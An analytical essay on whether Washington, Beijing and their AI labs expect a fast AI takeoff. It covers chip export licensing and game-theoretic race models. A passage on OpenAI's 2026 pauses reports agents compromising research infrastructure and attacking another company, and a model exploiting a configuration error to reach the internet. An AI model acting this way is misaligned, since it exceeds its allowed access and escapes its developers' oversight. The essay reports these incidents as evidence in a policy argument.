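For years most specialists thought Beijing was not "AGI-pilled", meaning it did not believe that AI able to outperform people at nearly everything was likely within years and worth a huge bet. Sheehan still sees a large difference in outlook. He told Thompson that Xi sees AI as a technology that helps many industries, and that Americans read every new result as a sign of whether AGI is close, while China's leaders look at the same results without that question in mind. Graylin similarly argues that the United States is sprinting towards AGI while China builds AI into its industry, so the two are not in the same race.

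Chinese writers close to policy give much the same description. Di Dongsheng, a professor at Renmin University in Beijing who often talks with officials, compares the American approach to a Daoist's search for immortality and the Chinese one to mastering the eighteen traditional weapons of martial arts. Di writes in *China's AI Strategy* that the "singularity", when machines surpass people, may never arrive. In his introduction to Chinese AI, he singles out ports, mines, hospitals and a café where robot arms make the coffee.

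Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics is the main dissenter in Thompson's interviews and calls himself an outlier. He thinks Chinese firms take AGI and recursive self-improvement more seriously than most people believe. Thompson adds that researchers in China are publishing more about AI that could control its own improvement, and that the old certainty is weakening.

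Much of this dispute disappears once Chinese companies are distinguished from the political leadership, because most of Chorzempa's evidence concerns the companies and Sheehan's concerns the leadership. Graylin says that neither government knew much about the innovations of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek before it became famous in January 2025, which would be odd if the Chinese state had been directing a race. He concedes that the state can still direct its companies when it sees a critical national interest. The remaining disagreement is therefore about how long a government would keep doubting a fast takeoff if its own laboratories kept telling it to expect one.

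In early 2025 ChinaTalk named two signs that would show a change of mind in China: the state or major investors radically centralising resources, and a change of tone in their public statements. By the end of 2026 the tone had changed. Sheehan now calls AI "far and away" the technology China's leaders care about most, whereas ChinaTalk had described it as one priority among many. When Anthropic released Mythos, its system for finding security flaws, officials reacted with alarm and pressed Chinese companies to match it, according to Mint. This reaction to a particular foreign capability looks more like catching up than a sprint to superintelligence. There is still little evidence of centralisation, and the purchase approvals for H200 chips count against it.

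Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Americans often mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements, resources for usable capability, and single examples for the whole country. China's 2017 plan is easy to misread in this way. Its 2030 target was for national standing in AI research and industry and was set before large language models existed, but some American accounts now treat it as the finish line of a race to AGI.

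### Washington's competing expectations

The title of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, suggests a belief in fast takeoff. But a government that held the diffusion view could adopt all three of the plan's priorities, which Di lists as faster innovation, more infrastructure, and leadership in international AI diplomacy and security. In the introduction to Di's essay, Rebecca Arcesati, an analyst at the Mercator Institute for China Studies, points out that Washington had recently moved from tightening controls on chip exports towards spreading American AI systems around the world. That strategy aims to win users, which would be a strange priority for officials who expected a decisive breakthrough in the lab within a few years.

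Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has come closest to stating the believer's position. "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this," he said at an event held by the news site Breitbart in September 2026, adding that nothing else would matter if China pulled away in AI. Sheehan paraphrases him as making an even stronger claim, that Chinese superintelligence could destroy American cyber and nuclear capabilities and leave the United States in permanent subservience. In the quoted remarks, Bessent expresses a belief in decisive advantage but does not forecast when superintelligence will arrive or how fast a lead would grow.

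Trump uses the vocabulary of people who expect a fast takeoff, but he applies it to a more familiar kind of technology. In September he wrote that whoever wins in AI wins. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit* reports that in Shenzhen in November he called "super intelligence" the greatest technological transformation since the Industrial Revolution and "almost completely good" apart from "some bad elements". He also said that Americans had just invented it, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*.

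If Americans have already invented superintelligence, the word must refer to the AI that exists today. Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* describes "super intelligence" as the administration's preferred term for AI. Diffusion theorists also like to compare AI to the Industrial Revolution, their favourite example, because it took generations to spread. Trump clearly thinks the United States must stay ahead, but his speeches give little sign that he expects AI to start improving itself and leave every rival helpless, or that he worries much about losing control of it. He promised at the same summit to resist any "globalist regulation" of the technology.

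Others in Washington do worry. UnHerd divides the national security hawks, who agree that China must not reach superintelligence first, into those who want to accelerate American development and those who would rather obstruct China's. Obstruction appeals more to officials who fear advanced AI itself, because beating China would be worth little if the United States then lost control of its own AI. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat from Arizona, has gone much further. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes her call to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

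These camps pull policy in different directions, and the administration's actions don't fit a single settled forecast. It licensed the H200 in December 2025. According to BigGo Finance, it then tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips just before the Shenzhen meeting in November 2026. The next day, after Trump and Xi had met, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

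### How wide the gap is

The common picture of an American believer facing a Chinese doubter is only partly right, and its accuracy depends on the belief in question.

The two governments appear to disagree most about whether AI could give one country a decisive advantage. Bessent describes a Chinese victory as the end of everything that matters, while Chen says falling behind would bring dependence, technology controls and a worse position on the battlefield. The difference is probably smaller than these quotations make it seem. The US administration would not have licensed H200 sales to China if it fully shared Bessent's view, and Beijing has good reasons not to reveal a fear of being overpowered.

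The two governments appear to differ less on speed, though the evidence is thin on both sides. Neither Trump nor Xi has publicly given a date for superintelligence or a length for the takeoff. China's AI+ plan and Trump's comparison of AI with the Industrial Revolution both fit a slow spread over many years. In a formal safety framework, however, Chinese officials have written about sudden leaps in intelligence. If anyone clearly expects a fast takeoff, it is a group of American hawks and company leaders who influence Washington but do not control it.

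Washington and Beijing have nearly reversed their usual roles on the control of AI. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reports that Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that AI must always remain under human control. The Chinese Communist Party's theory journal has also discussed a threat to human survival, while Trump speaks of a few bad elements. But Beijing has not slowed its companies in response to this worry, and Xi's warnings also serve his campaign against American chip controls, which he criticises as an abuse of national security. His warnings therefore deserve some weight, but less than a Chinese decision to halt a large training run would.

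During 2026 the Chinese side moved towards the believer's view on speed and control, at least in print, but its spending plans still focused on diffusion. American statements moved further towards the believer's view on decisive advantage. The two sides' views therefore probably moved closer together on whether AI could suddenly race ahead, and probably further apart on what a country would gain by getting there first. Both judgements rest mostly on statements, which are the easiest kind of evidence to produce.

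Each side may be more wrong about what the other expects than about AI itself. Di tells Chinese readers that Americans hope to win the strategic competition by reaching the singularity, and fear that China will get there first. Qian reports that people in Washington keep describing China as catching up or about to win, although its models have consistently trailed in evaluations over the past year. She asked several of them how large a lead the United States would need before it could slow down, and nobody had a clear answer.

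## AI companies that expect more than their governments do

The people who run the most advanced AI companies expect faster change than most officials in their own countries do. The difference is obvious in the United States and partly hidden in China. The people who own a country's models may therefore expect rapid change while the officials who issue its export licences doubt it.

### American companies on self-improvement

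Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* describes a path to AI that designs and trains its own successor. Anthropic does not regard this as inevitable, but warns that it "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". The essay describes three possible futures: progress stalls while today's AI spreads through the economy, AI does most of the development work while people still choose its direction, or AI builds its successors alone. Anthropic considers a stall unlikely and thinks it is probably heading for the second future.

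Anthropic's evidence is strongest for well-defined work. The company gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks for a faster version. In May 2025 its best model made the code about 3 times as fast, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The models' judgement has improved less. At 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, Mythos Preview proposed a better next step 64 per cent of the time, but at 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20 per cent of the time. Another copy of Claude judged which steps were better.

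In September OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports strong progress towards a fully fledged automated researcher by March 2028. By mid-August the company's agents were working 3.1 workdays for every human workday in the research organisation. But people had to intervene in more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, and OpenAI admits it does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely.

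Both companies expect AI to take off fast, but it is much less clear that they expect the leader to gain a decisive advantage. Neither document claims that the first country to automate AI research could dictate to the others. Anthropic expects drug trials, elections and much of daily life to keep their own pace after AI can build itself, which is similar to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about adoption.

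### Chinese companies on superintelligence

In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, devoted his keynote at the company's annual conference to superintelligence. He said that AGI now seemed inevitable and would be only a beginning. The essay *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou* (2025), which reproduces the speech, describes it as the first time a major Chinese technology company had seriously preached superintelligence. Wu expected AI to learn from human text, then act in the world with tools, and finally improve itself. He said that Alibaba was investing 380 billion yuan in computing power over three years.

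Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, spoke more privately, in a four-hour talk to investors in May 2026. A purported transcript spread across the Chinese internet in July. According to TechNode (2026), Liang put AGI research ahead of consumer traffic and near-term revenue. OODA Loop reported that he also named access to computing power as the main gap between China and the United States. Bloomberg had not verified the transcript when it reported on the leak, but TMTPost's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026) had reported the same priority two months earlier, so the evidence for it does not depend on the leak.

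Other Chinese companies talk about AGI openly. In January Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, co-hosted a summit called AGI-Next with Tsinghua University. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) lists among the speakers Zhipu's founder Tang Jie, Moonshot's chief executive Yang Zhilin and Tencent's principal AI researcher Yao Shunyu, who used to work at OpenAI.

Not all of these companies mean the same thing by self-improvement as their American counterparts. Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* traces a recurring idea among Chinese founders and scientists that an AI needs a model of how the physical world responds to actions, then a body to act with, and then a way to learn from the results. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, describes this as building a brain, giving it hands and feet, and feeding what happens back into the model. Tencent and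 ByteDance have invested heavily in the first part, known as world models. Wu's speech fits the pattern, since his last stage depends on AI that learns directly from the physical world. Qian concludes that the Chinese self-improvement loop is larger than the American one and would take much longer to complete.

A loop of this kind would produce a slower takeoff. Robots have to pick things up and drop them at ordinary speed, so a leader could not pull away in a few weeks, as it might if the whole loop ran in software.

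Martin Chorzempa, the economist who described himself to Thompson as an outlier, thinks Chinese companies are closer to the American view than this suggests. He points out that DeepSeek and Moonshot both name AGI as their goal, and that other laboratories discuss recursive self-improvement on calls with investors. He thinks Chinese companies see themselves as fast followers that can borrow American work on safety. By contrast, Brian Tse, who runs the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI* that Chinese researchers care less about timelines and self-improvement than about useful applications.

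Some of Qian's own evidence supports Chorzempa. In February 2026 the Chinese company MiniMax claimed that AI was generating 80 per cent of its newly committed code, and Anthropic reported a similar share for May. Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, described a system that feeds records of its agents' work back into training and that had found more than 100 new model designs in two days. Neither Chinese organisation used the term recursive self-improvement. Qian thinks they didn't need to, because automating code is useful whatever one believes about AGI. Chinese companies may therefore differ from American ones more in their theory than in their programmers' daily work.

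Some Chinese companies side with the government. Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, argues that China should use AI for practical development problems and leave the philosophical questions to the Americans.

### Why companies and governments disagree

Companies see their models before governments do. Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview before its release and could watch it do work that had recently taken them days. Officials learn about the same model from briefings or published scores. Anthropic planned to take the subject to lawmakers, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), but what staff learn from months of daily use is hard to convey in a meeting.

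Chinese companies may have less cause for alarm. According to a Bloomberg columnist in Mint, Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter the dangers Americans were debating. He suggested that developers might have to speed up before they could "feel the risks". If he is right, Chinese companies will expect more from AI as their models catch up.

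Companies also attract people who already believe in AGI. Someone who thinks it is a fantasy has little reason to join a laboratory that exists to build it. Jordan Schneider, the founder of ChinaTalk, told Thompson that science fiction about life after AGI had deeply shaped the people building AI in the West. If a thousand employees agree that a takeoff is near, that is therefore much weaker evidence than the same agreement among a thousand people chosen at random. The employees still have information that outsiders lack, but an outsider can't easily tell how much of their confidence comes from it.

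Officials also discount what AI companies say because those companies gain when investors and customers think AI is about to become much more powerful. Suppose an official gives a fast takeoff a 20 per cent chance, and thinks a company would be 90 per cent likely to announce that one was near if it were true and 80 per cent likely if it were not. The announcement should raise the official's estimate only to 22 per cent. This discounting is sensible, but it means that a sincere warning changes the official's estimate no more than a sales pitch does.

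Chinese officials have their own reasons to be sceptical. *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou* describes a 2025 visit to China's technology parks, where the products included a "DeepSeek AI air conditioner" that looked like any other and a smart mirror that checked whether visitors had applied sunscreen evenly. Many such products seemed to exist to satisfy policy directives and attract public funds.

Chinese founders also have political reasons to keep quiet. Jack Ma, Alibaba's co-founder, criticised China's regulators in a 2020 speech. The stock-market listing of his finance company, Ant, which would have been the largest ever, then collapsed, and regulators cracked down on ride-hailing, tutoring and e-commerce companies. Many founders stopped making grand predictions in public. Qian notes that state-backed laboratories now present their AGI research as a contribution to the government's AI+ plan.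 Comparing public statements will probably exaggerate the difference between the two industries, because American companies have reason to overstate their expectations and Chinese companies have reason to disguise theirs.

### Whether the belief is marketing

Fortune (2026) pointed out that Anthropic published its warning about self-improvement while preparing to go public at a value of almost $1 trillion. Warning that a machine might soon outgrow human control also makes it look like an impressive product. Zhang Peng described his self-improving AI in an interview shortly before Zhipu's own listing, and Wu's company rents out the computing power that he told his audience would be needed in the future.

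Both American documents contain admissions that a pure advertisement would leave out. Anthropic concedes that the eightfold rise in code per engineer almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, and OpenAI reports how often people had to rescue its agents. These admissions are only limited evidence that the documents aren't promotional, though, because candour about details can make a large claim more persuasive.

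Sacrifices that a company would not make unless it held a belief are better evidence of that belief, and the obvious candidates are OpenAI's pauses of 2026. On 20 July, after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down its training system. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In September a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again. It restarted on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

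OpenAI's own figures show that the restrictions set back its work less than they might seem to. On 7 August it put tighter limits on Astra, its most advanced model, because of the model's possible hacking ability. Over the following week the processors it allocated to Astra-class training fell by a further 59.2 per cent, but researchers found other uses for the chips. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which made up about 85 per cent of the loss. OpenAI lost 25 days on its best models but filled some of that time with other experiments, so the overall setback was modest.

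OpenAI might have paused even if its stated fears were only marketing, since its agents had attacked another company and it had lawyers, customers and regulators to think about. Suppose an observer starts with even odds that OpenAI sincerely fears its own models. If a sincere company would pause nine times in ten after such an incident and an insincere one six times in ten, the pause raises the probability of sincerity from 50 to 60 per cent. Even then, the pause is evidence more of fears about controlling AI than of beliefs about how fast it will advance, because a company can fear that an agent will break into other people's computers without expecting the agent to build its successor.

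Anthropic has promised more, but conditionally. It expects it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, and argues that a pause by one laboratory would mostly change who is in the lead. This makes Anthropic a conditional racer, meaning that it would prefer nobody raced but races while its rivals do. The promise doesn't require Anthropic to do anything until someone builds a way to verify that others have slowed down, so it is weak evidence of sincerity.

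The best evidence of sincere belief may come from DeepSeek. Liang put up 40 per cent of its first outside funding round of 50 billion yuan himself, according to the consultancy Momentum Works, and he appears to have given up revenue to do research. Marketing normally aims at customers, but he seems to have meant his remarks to stay private, since a Bloomberg report in Fortune (2026) says he suspended a later round partly out of frustration at the leak. Each of these things has other explanations. His own money helps him keep control of the company, and the leaked remarks about relying on Nvidia's chips were awkward for a national champion. Together his actions are still harder to explain as salesmanship than anything Alibaba or Anthropic has published.

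### Racing without the state

A company that expects a fast takeoff can act on that belief without its government's agreement, as long as investors will fund it. Alibaba announced 380 billion yuan of spending in February 2025, six months before the State Council published the AI+ plan, which barely covers frontier AI. A rival government that sees the data centres being built may conclude that the whole country is racing when only some of its companies are.

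States can still limit such a race through chips, electricity and money, and a state that invests in a company may not share its aim. TMTPost reported in May that China's state semiconductor fund was due to join DeepSeek's funding round, and Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) describes DeepSeek as now partially state-owned. A government would want a stake in its most famous AI company even if it expected AI to spread slowly.

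### Selling the rival the decisive chips

The decision to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China shows what can happen when a government does not share its AI laboratories' expectations. After Trump decided in December 2025 to allow sales to approved Chinese customers, the Commerce Department began reviewing licence applications case by case instead of presuming it would deny them. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China despite $2.4 billion in* (2026), exports to China could not exceed half the number shipped to American customers or reduce American supply, a third party in the United States had to test the chips, and the government charged a 25 per cent tariff. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, argued that sales on these terms would strengthen American technology.

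Someone who holds the diffusion view could defend all of this, because American buyers come first, the Treasury earns money and Chinese companies keep using American chips, which by then were two generations old. Someone who expects AI to take off quickly would see a serious mistake. Anthropic predicts in its essay that once AI can build its own successors, the supply of computing power will largely set the pace of progress, and Liang thinks computing power is what China lacks. Between December and May, Washington approved 879,000 chips for Chinese companies, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). That is nearly as many as the roughly one million AI chips that China added in all of 2024, by one estimate.

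Washington did refuse to approve most of the 3.4 million chips that companies had applied to ship. Eastland and Ford's *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* reports that Alibaba got 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 it wanted. A government certain of either view would be unlikely to approve a quarter of the chips requested. The approvals may not reflect any forecast. Nvidia's chief executive had lobbied hard for them, and The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Kessler pressed his staff to speed them up.

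Beijing then held most of the chips back. By May about ten Chinese companies had American permission to buy, but none had received a delivery. The first chips arrived in August under case-by-case import licences. Several large internet companies eventually got about 10,000 each, while some 600,000 chips remained in Hong Kong without permission to enter the mainland. If the Chinese government had shared Liang's view of computing power, it would have let them in at once.

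However, the import limits are weaker evidence than they first appear that Beijing does not expect an imminent takeoff. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James 2026) reports that most of each company's American allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland. A Chinese laboratory could still train models on chips in a foreign data centre, while Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei kept their domestic customers. Even a government that expected an imminent takeoff might accept that arrangement. If such a government would ration imports one time in four, rather than one time in ten, the rationing lowers an analyst's estimate that Beijing expects an imminent takeoff from 30 per cent to about 21 per cent, rather than to about 10 per cent.

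By November the trade had largely stopped. Nvidia told investors on the 17th that it was no longer shipping these chips to China, but did not explain why. That week the Commerce Department announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips abroad, which would close the route that Beijing had left open. On the 19th the House Foreign Affairs Committee published the licences. Washington had moved closer to the policy that a believer in the laboratories' forecasts would choose, but it did so amid a scandal over chip smuggling, and nothing suggests that officials had accepted those forecasts.

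### Whom a rival should believe

A Chinese intelligence analyst who reads both Anthropic's essay and the H200 licences has to reconcile them. The company may be exaggerating, or Washington may not be listening to it. Washington may also know what American laboratories expect but think old chips are too weak to matter. If the company is exaggerating, the safest response is to do nothing, but either of the other explanations might justify an urgent programme.

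An American analyst has a similar problem with China. NBC News was reporting on American interest in China's talk of superintelligence within ten days of Wu's speech, according to CSET's *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025). An analyst who relies on the AI+ plan may miss what the laboratories are doing, while one who relies on Liang's statements may assume the Politburo shares his ambitions. The second mistake is more tempting because the state owns part of DeepSeek.

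Qian advises giving less weight to vocabulary, because Chinese researchers have no incentive to use the words Western analysts listen for. Evidence of capability is more useful, such as how much research AI does inside a laboratory and how many chips the laboratory can use for one training run. Analysts can learn from this evidence what a company could do, but not how its government would use that capability.

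A government's intentions can also change quickly. A state that has dismissed a technology normally needs years to build a programme, but a state whose companies already lead in it could take over an existing one. In 2021 Beijing wrecked the business of China's largest private tutoring companies almost at once, and it already has a stake in DeepSeek. Dean Ball, an American AI policy analyst whom Qian quotes, thinks China could be dangerous if it came to believe in AGI late, because latecomers have to pay more to catch up.

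If a government took over an AI company, a rival country would get little warning, because the data centres, the models and most of the staff would stay the same. A cautious rival may therefore plan against the other country's most ambitious laboratory, whatever that country's government believes about how fast AI will advance.

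## When a state that expects a fast takeoff races alone

A state that starts racing towards AGI cannot know whether its rival will follow. Game theory can show which beliefs would make following worthwhile and how strong they need to be, though it can't predict what a particular government will do. Most formal models of an AI race give both sides the same beliefs, so modelling a race between a state that expects a fast takeoff and one that doubts it requires adapting one of them.

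### A race between states that agree

In RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) present a simple model in which two countries each choose once, at the same time, between a baseline pace of AI development and an accelerated pace that puts less effort into reducing risk. The country that reaches AGI first receives A, and the other receives B, the value of adopting AGI that somebody else built. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is between zero and one half. If at least one country accelerates, both lose c, which accounts for dangers such as losing control of the AI, its use to make weapons of mass destruction, or conflict between great powers.

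Suppose the rival keeps to the baseline pace. A country that does the same can expect 0.5A + 0.5B. If it accelerates instead, it can expect (1 − x)A + xB − c. Subtracting one from the other shows that accelerating pays when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is the extra chance of coming first, multiplied by how much better first place is than second. If x is 0.3, accelerating raises a country's chance of coming first from 50 to 70 per cent. If first place is worth 100 more than second, the left side is 20, so the country accelerates when c is 8 and holds back when c is 25.

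When the condition holds, the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each accelerates regardless of what the other does, and both end up worse off by c than if neither had. When c is larger than the left side of the condition, they are in a coordination game. Both countries prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing, but neither wants to be the first to abandon either one.

If its rival is already accelerating, a country bears c whatever it does, so c does not affect its decision. It can expect xA + (1 − x)B − c if it stays slow and 0.5A + 0.5B − c if it accelerates. Accelerating is better by (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is positive whenever first place is worth more than second. In this model a country therefore always follows a racer, even if it is a doubter that thinks AGI is worth only slightly more to the winner than to the loser.

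That result is too strong to describe real governments, because in the model the only downside of accelerating is the racer's share of the common danger. Accelerating requires no extra chips or power stations and takes no engineers away from other work. Abraham and colleagues also assume that both countries have the same information and perceive the benefits and risks the same way. They leave differing perceptions to future work, along with the possibility that the United States cares more about building frontier models and China more about spreading them.

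### Adding a price and a disagreement

Adding two variables to the RAND model lets it represent a country that doubts a fast takeoff. These additions are an illustration with invented numbers and are not part of the original model. The first is k, a private cost that a country bears only if it races, and the second is q, the probability it assigns to a fast takeoff with a decisive prize for the leader. If that takeoff happens, first place is worth 100 more than second. If AI spreads gradually instead, first place is worth only 5 more, so the expected gap A − B is 5 + 95q. In this example, x is 0.3, c is 8 and k is 2.

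A country will race against a racing rival only if the extra chance of coming first is worth more than the private cost, which means 0.2 × (5 + 95q) must be more than 2. This holds when q is above about 5 per cent. The country will race even if its rival holds back only if the same quantity is more than c + k, which is 10, so q must be above about 47 per cent. Between these two thresholds, it races only if its rival does.

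These thresholds are demanding. The officials who multiplied out the steps of the argument for decisive advantage arrived at 13.5 per cent and about 52 per cent. The believer, at about 52 per cent, is only just confident enough to race whatever its rival does. The doubter, at 13.5 per cent, thinks the believer is probably wrong but races too. The believer would race alone only if its rival put the chance of a fast takeoff below one in twenty, which is much closer to dismissing the idea than to doubting it.

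A doubter that stays out still expects to lose from the race. One that puts q at 3 per cent expects a gap of about 7.9, so it loses about 1.6 in chances of coming first when the rival races, and it also bears the shared danger of 8. Matching the rival would recover the 1.6 but use up 2, so it stays out. But it would give up much more than 2 to stop the rival from racing at all, by offering it something or, if relations were bad enough, by sabotaging it. The doubter is indifferent to the race only if it also thinks the danger is small. From outside, a government that thinks both the prize and the danger are imaginary looks the same as one that is frightened but sees no point in joining.

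### Believers who would rather nobody raced

A state that believes in a fast takeoff doesn't always start the race. Suppose a state is certain of a fast takeoff, and so expects a gap of 100, but puts the shared danger at 25. Racing first would gain it 20 and cost it 27, so it holds back. If its rival races, the danger exists anyway, so it races too, gaining 20 at a cost of 2. Such a state is a conditional racer. With these numbers, a state certain of a fast takeoff races first only if it puts the danger below 18.

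This case may be common if, as *The Manhattan Trap* argues, a decisive prize and a high risk of losing control go together. If the danger in the illustration rises steadily with q, from 8 when a fast takeoff is impossible to 25 when it is certain, then no state should race first, however confident it is of a fast takeoff, because the danger it expects grows almost as fast as the gain it expects.

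Anthropic, which has made a conditional promise to pause, describes itself in similar terms, as does at least one other company. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who was asked in January whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered, "I think so."

Fear makes a conditional racer hold back, but its restraint is not secure. Suppose the frightened believer isn't sure what its rival will do. Racing adds to the danger only if the rival would otherwise have held back, so if the rival races with probability r, the believer expects to gain 20 − 2 − 25(1 − r), which is positive once r passes 28 per cent. For the doubter at 13.5 per cent, with the original danger of 8, the threshold is about 80 per cent. The frightened believer wants to avoid a race much more than the doubter does, yet a much weaker suspicion is enough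 to make it start one, because it thinks coming second would be so much worse.

A believer like this should be relieved to learn that its rival thinks a fast takeoff is nearly impossible. A rival that would ignore a race won't start one for the same prize, so the believer can safely hold back. But the believer has to know about the rival's doubts, and people in Washington who think China is about to win do not. If the doubter doesn't make its doubts known, the frightened believer has to guess whether its rival will race, and a one-in-three chance is enough to make the believer race.

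### How far the thresholds move

The figures of 5 and 47 per cent depend on the invented numbers. The table gives the probability of a fast takeoff above which a state behaves in each way, with one number changed at a time.

| Change to the illustration | Follows a racer above | Races regardless above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 47% |
| Racing costs 6, up from 2 | 26% | 68% |
| Shared danger is 25, up from 8 | 5% | never |
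| Shared danger is 1, down from 8 | 5% | 11% |
| First place is worth 12 more without a takeoff, up from 5 | any probability | 43% |
| First place is worth 40 more in a takeoff, down from 100 | 14% | never |
| The slower state comes first 45% of the time, up from 30% | 37% | never |

A state's private cost of racing affects what its rival can infer from its decision. A state short of advanced chips has to pay more to race, so it may think a fast takeoff has a one-in-five chance and still stay out. Its rival sees only that it has not joined the race. If American export controls raise China's cost of racing, China's staying out is weaker evidence of what Beijing expects, and cheaper chips could lead China to race even if its expectations stayed the same.

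Doubting the danger makes a state more willing to race, whereas doubting the takeoff makes it less willing. A state that puts c at 1 will start a race once it gives a decisive advantage an 11 per cent chance, while a more worried state with the same expectations would wait until 47 per cent. People who regard AI as an ordinary technology often doubt both the takeoff and the catastrophe, so the effect depends on how strongly officials hold each doubt. A government that thinks talk of losing control is foolish, but gives a decisive advantage one chance in eight, would race first.

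A doubter may also follow a racer even if it gives a fast takeoff zero probability. It will do so if it expects first place to be worth 12 more than second in a world of gradual change, perhaps because the leader would build better drones or break more codes. So will any government that thinks ordinary military competition justifies racing. The indifferent doubter has to believe that a lead is worth little, which is a stronger claim than that a lead will not be decisive.

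The cancellation of c also depends on Abraham and colleagues' assumption that the danger is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. They acknowledge that a second racer might add to it. If so, the extra danger works like a private cost. An addition of 2 would raise the threshold for following from 5 to about 16 per cent, so a doubter who thinks a second racer adds danger has more reason to stay out.

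### How the expected date changes the choice

The date at which a state expects AGI also affects its choice, whatever it thinks about takeoff speed. Abraham and colleagues extend their model to repeated rounds, in each of which AGI fails to arrive with probability p. Until it does, countries earn returns from the AI they already have. Call these returns C when both keep to the baseline pace and F for a country that accelerates alone. If each country fixes its pace in advance, mutual restraint is stable when

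((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F

Suppose the middle term is 12 for a believer, and the steady pace yields 3 more per round in the meantime. If AGI has an even chance of arriving each round, the left side is 12, so the believer races. If the chance is one in ten, the left side is about 1.3, so it holds back. Two governments could agree about the takeoff itself and still choose differently, because one expects AGI soon and the other expects many rounds of ordinary returns first. A government committed to AI in factories and hospitals is likely to put a high value on C.

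When the game is repeated, countries can also deter each other with threats. In the version that Abraham and colleagues analyse, both countries keep to the baseline until one accelerates, and then both accelerate for good. This threat is enough to keep both at the baseline if AGI is unlikely in any given round and both do better under mutual restraint than mutual racing. The threat is credible because, in the RAND model, a country always wants to race if its rival does. But once racing has a private cost, a state that puts the probability of a fast takeoff below 5 per cent has no reason to carry out the threat, and a believer that reads its rival correctly will know this. The doubter's scepticism therefore reassures a frightened believer but removes one of the things that might restrain a confident one.

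### What other models say about information and belief

Other formal models deal with what rivals know about each other's progress. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an influential early one, *Racing to the Precipice*, in 2016. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, it shows that competitive pressure leads teams to skimp on safety, and that knowing too much about a rival's progress can make disaster more likely. In 2024, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager modeled rivals who differ in capability and lack full information about each other. Abraham and colleagues cite their work for the idea that changing what rivals know can promote cooperation. Both models also support the view that rivals are most tempted to cut corners when they are almost level, so learning that a competitor has caught up can be more dangerous than not knowing.

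Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, take a more favourable view of openness. In their model, two firms choose how fast to advance, while a safety threshold, such as the state of research on controlling AI, advances at a steady speed. Disaster becomes possible only when the leading firm gets ahead of the threshold. Instead of racing or stopping, the firms can therefore advance together at the speed of safety research. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

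Whether the firms race or pace each other depends on how the danger compares with the profit from getting ahead. Suppose a firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, and the risk of disaster is constant beyond the safety threshold. If that risk is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot keep pacing each other for good. If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and perpetual all-out racing is not. In between, either can happen. In one example from this middle range, a leading firm faces a rival that never slows down. The leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit if it slows down and 0.3448 if it races. It therefore keeps racing for a difference of less than 2 per cent, even though both firms would do better if they paced each other.

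Under these formulas, pairs of firms that face the same danger can behave differently because they expect different gains from a lead. Suppose safety advances at half the maximum speed of AI, so that g is 0.5, β is 1, and the disaster rate is 0.9. Two firms that both put α at 3 cannot sustain pacing, because 0.9 is below the lower cutoff of 1. For two firms that both put α at 1.5, all-out racing is not an equilibrium, because 0.9 is above the upper cutoff of 0.75. Fudenberg and Koh do not study a race between one firm of each kind, which would be the closest match to a believer facing a doubter.

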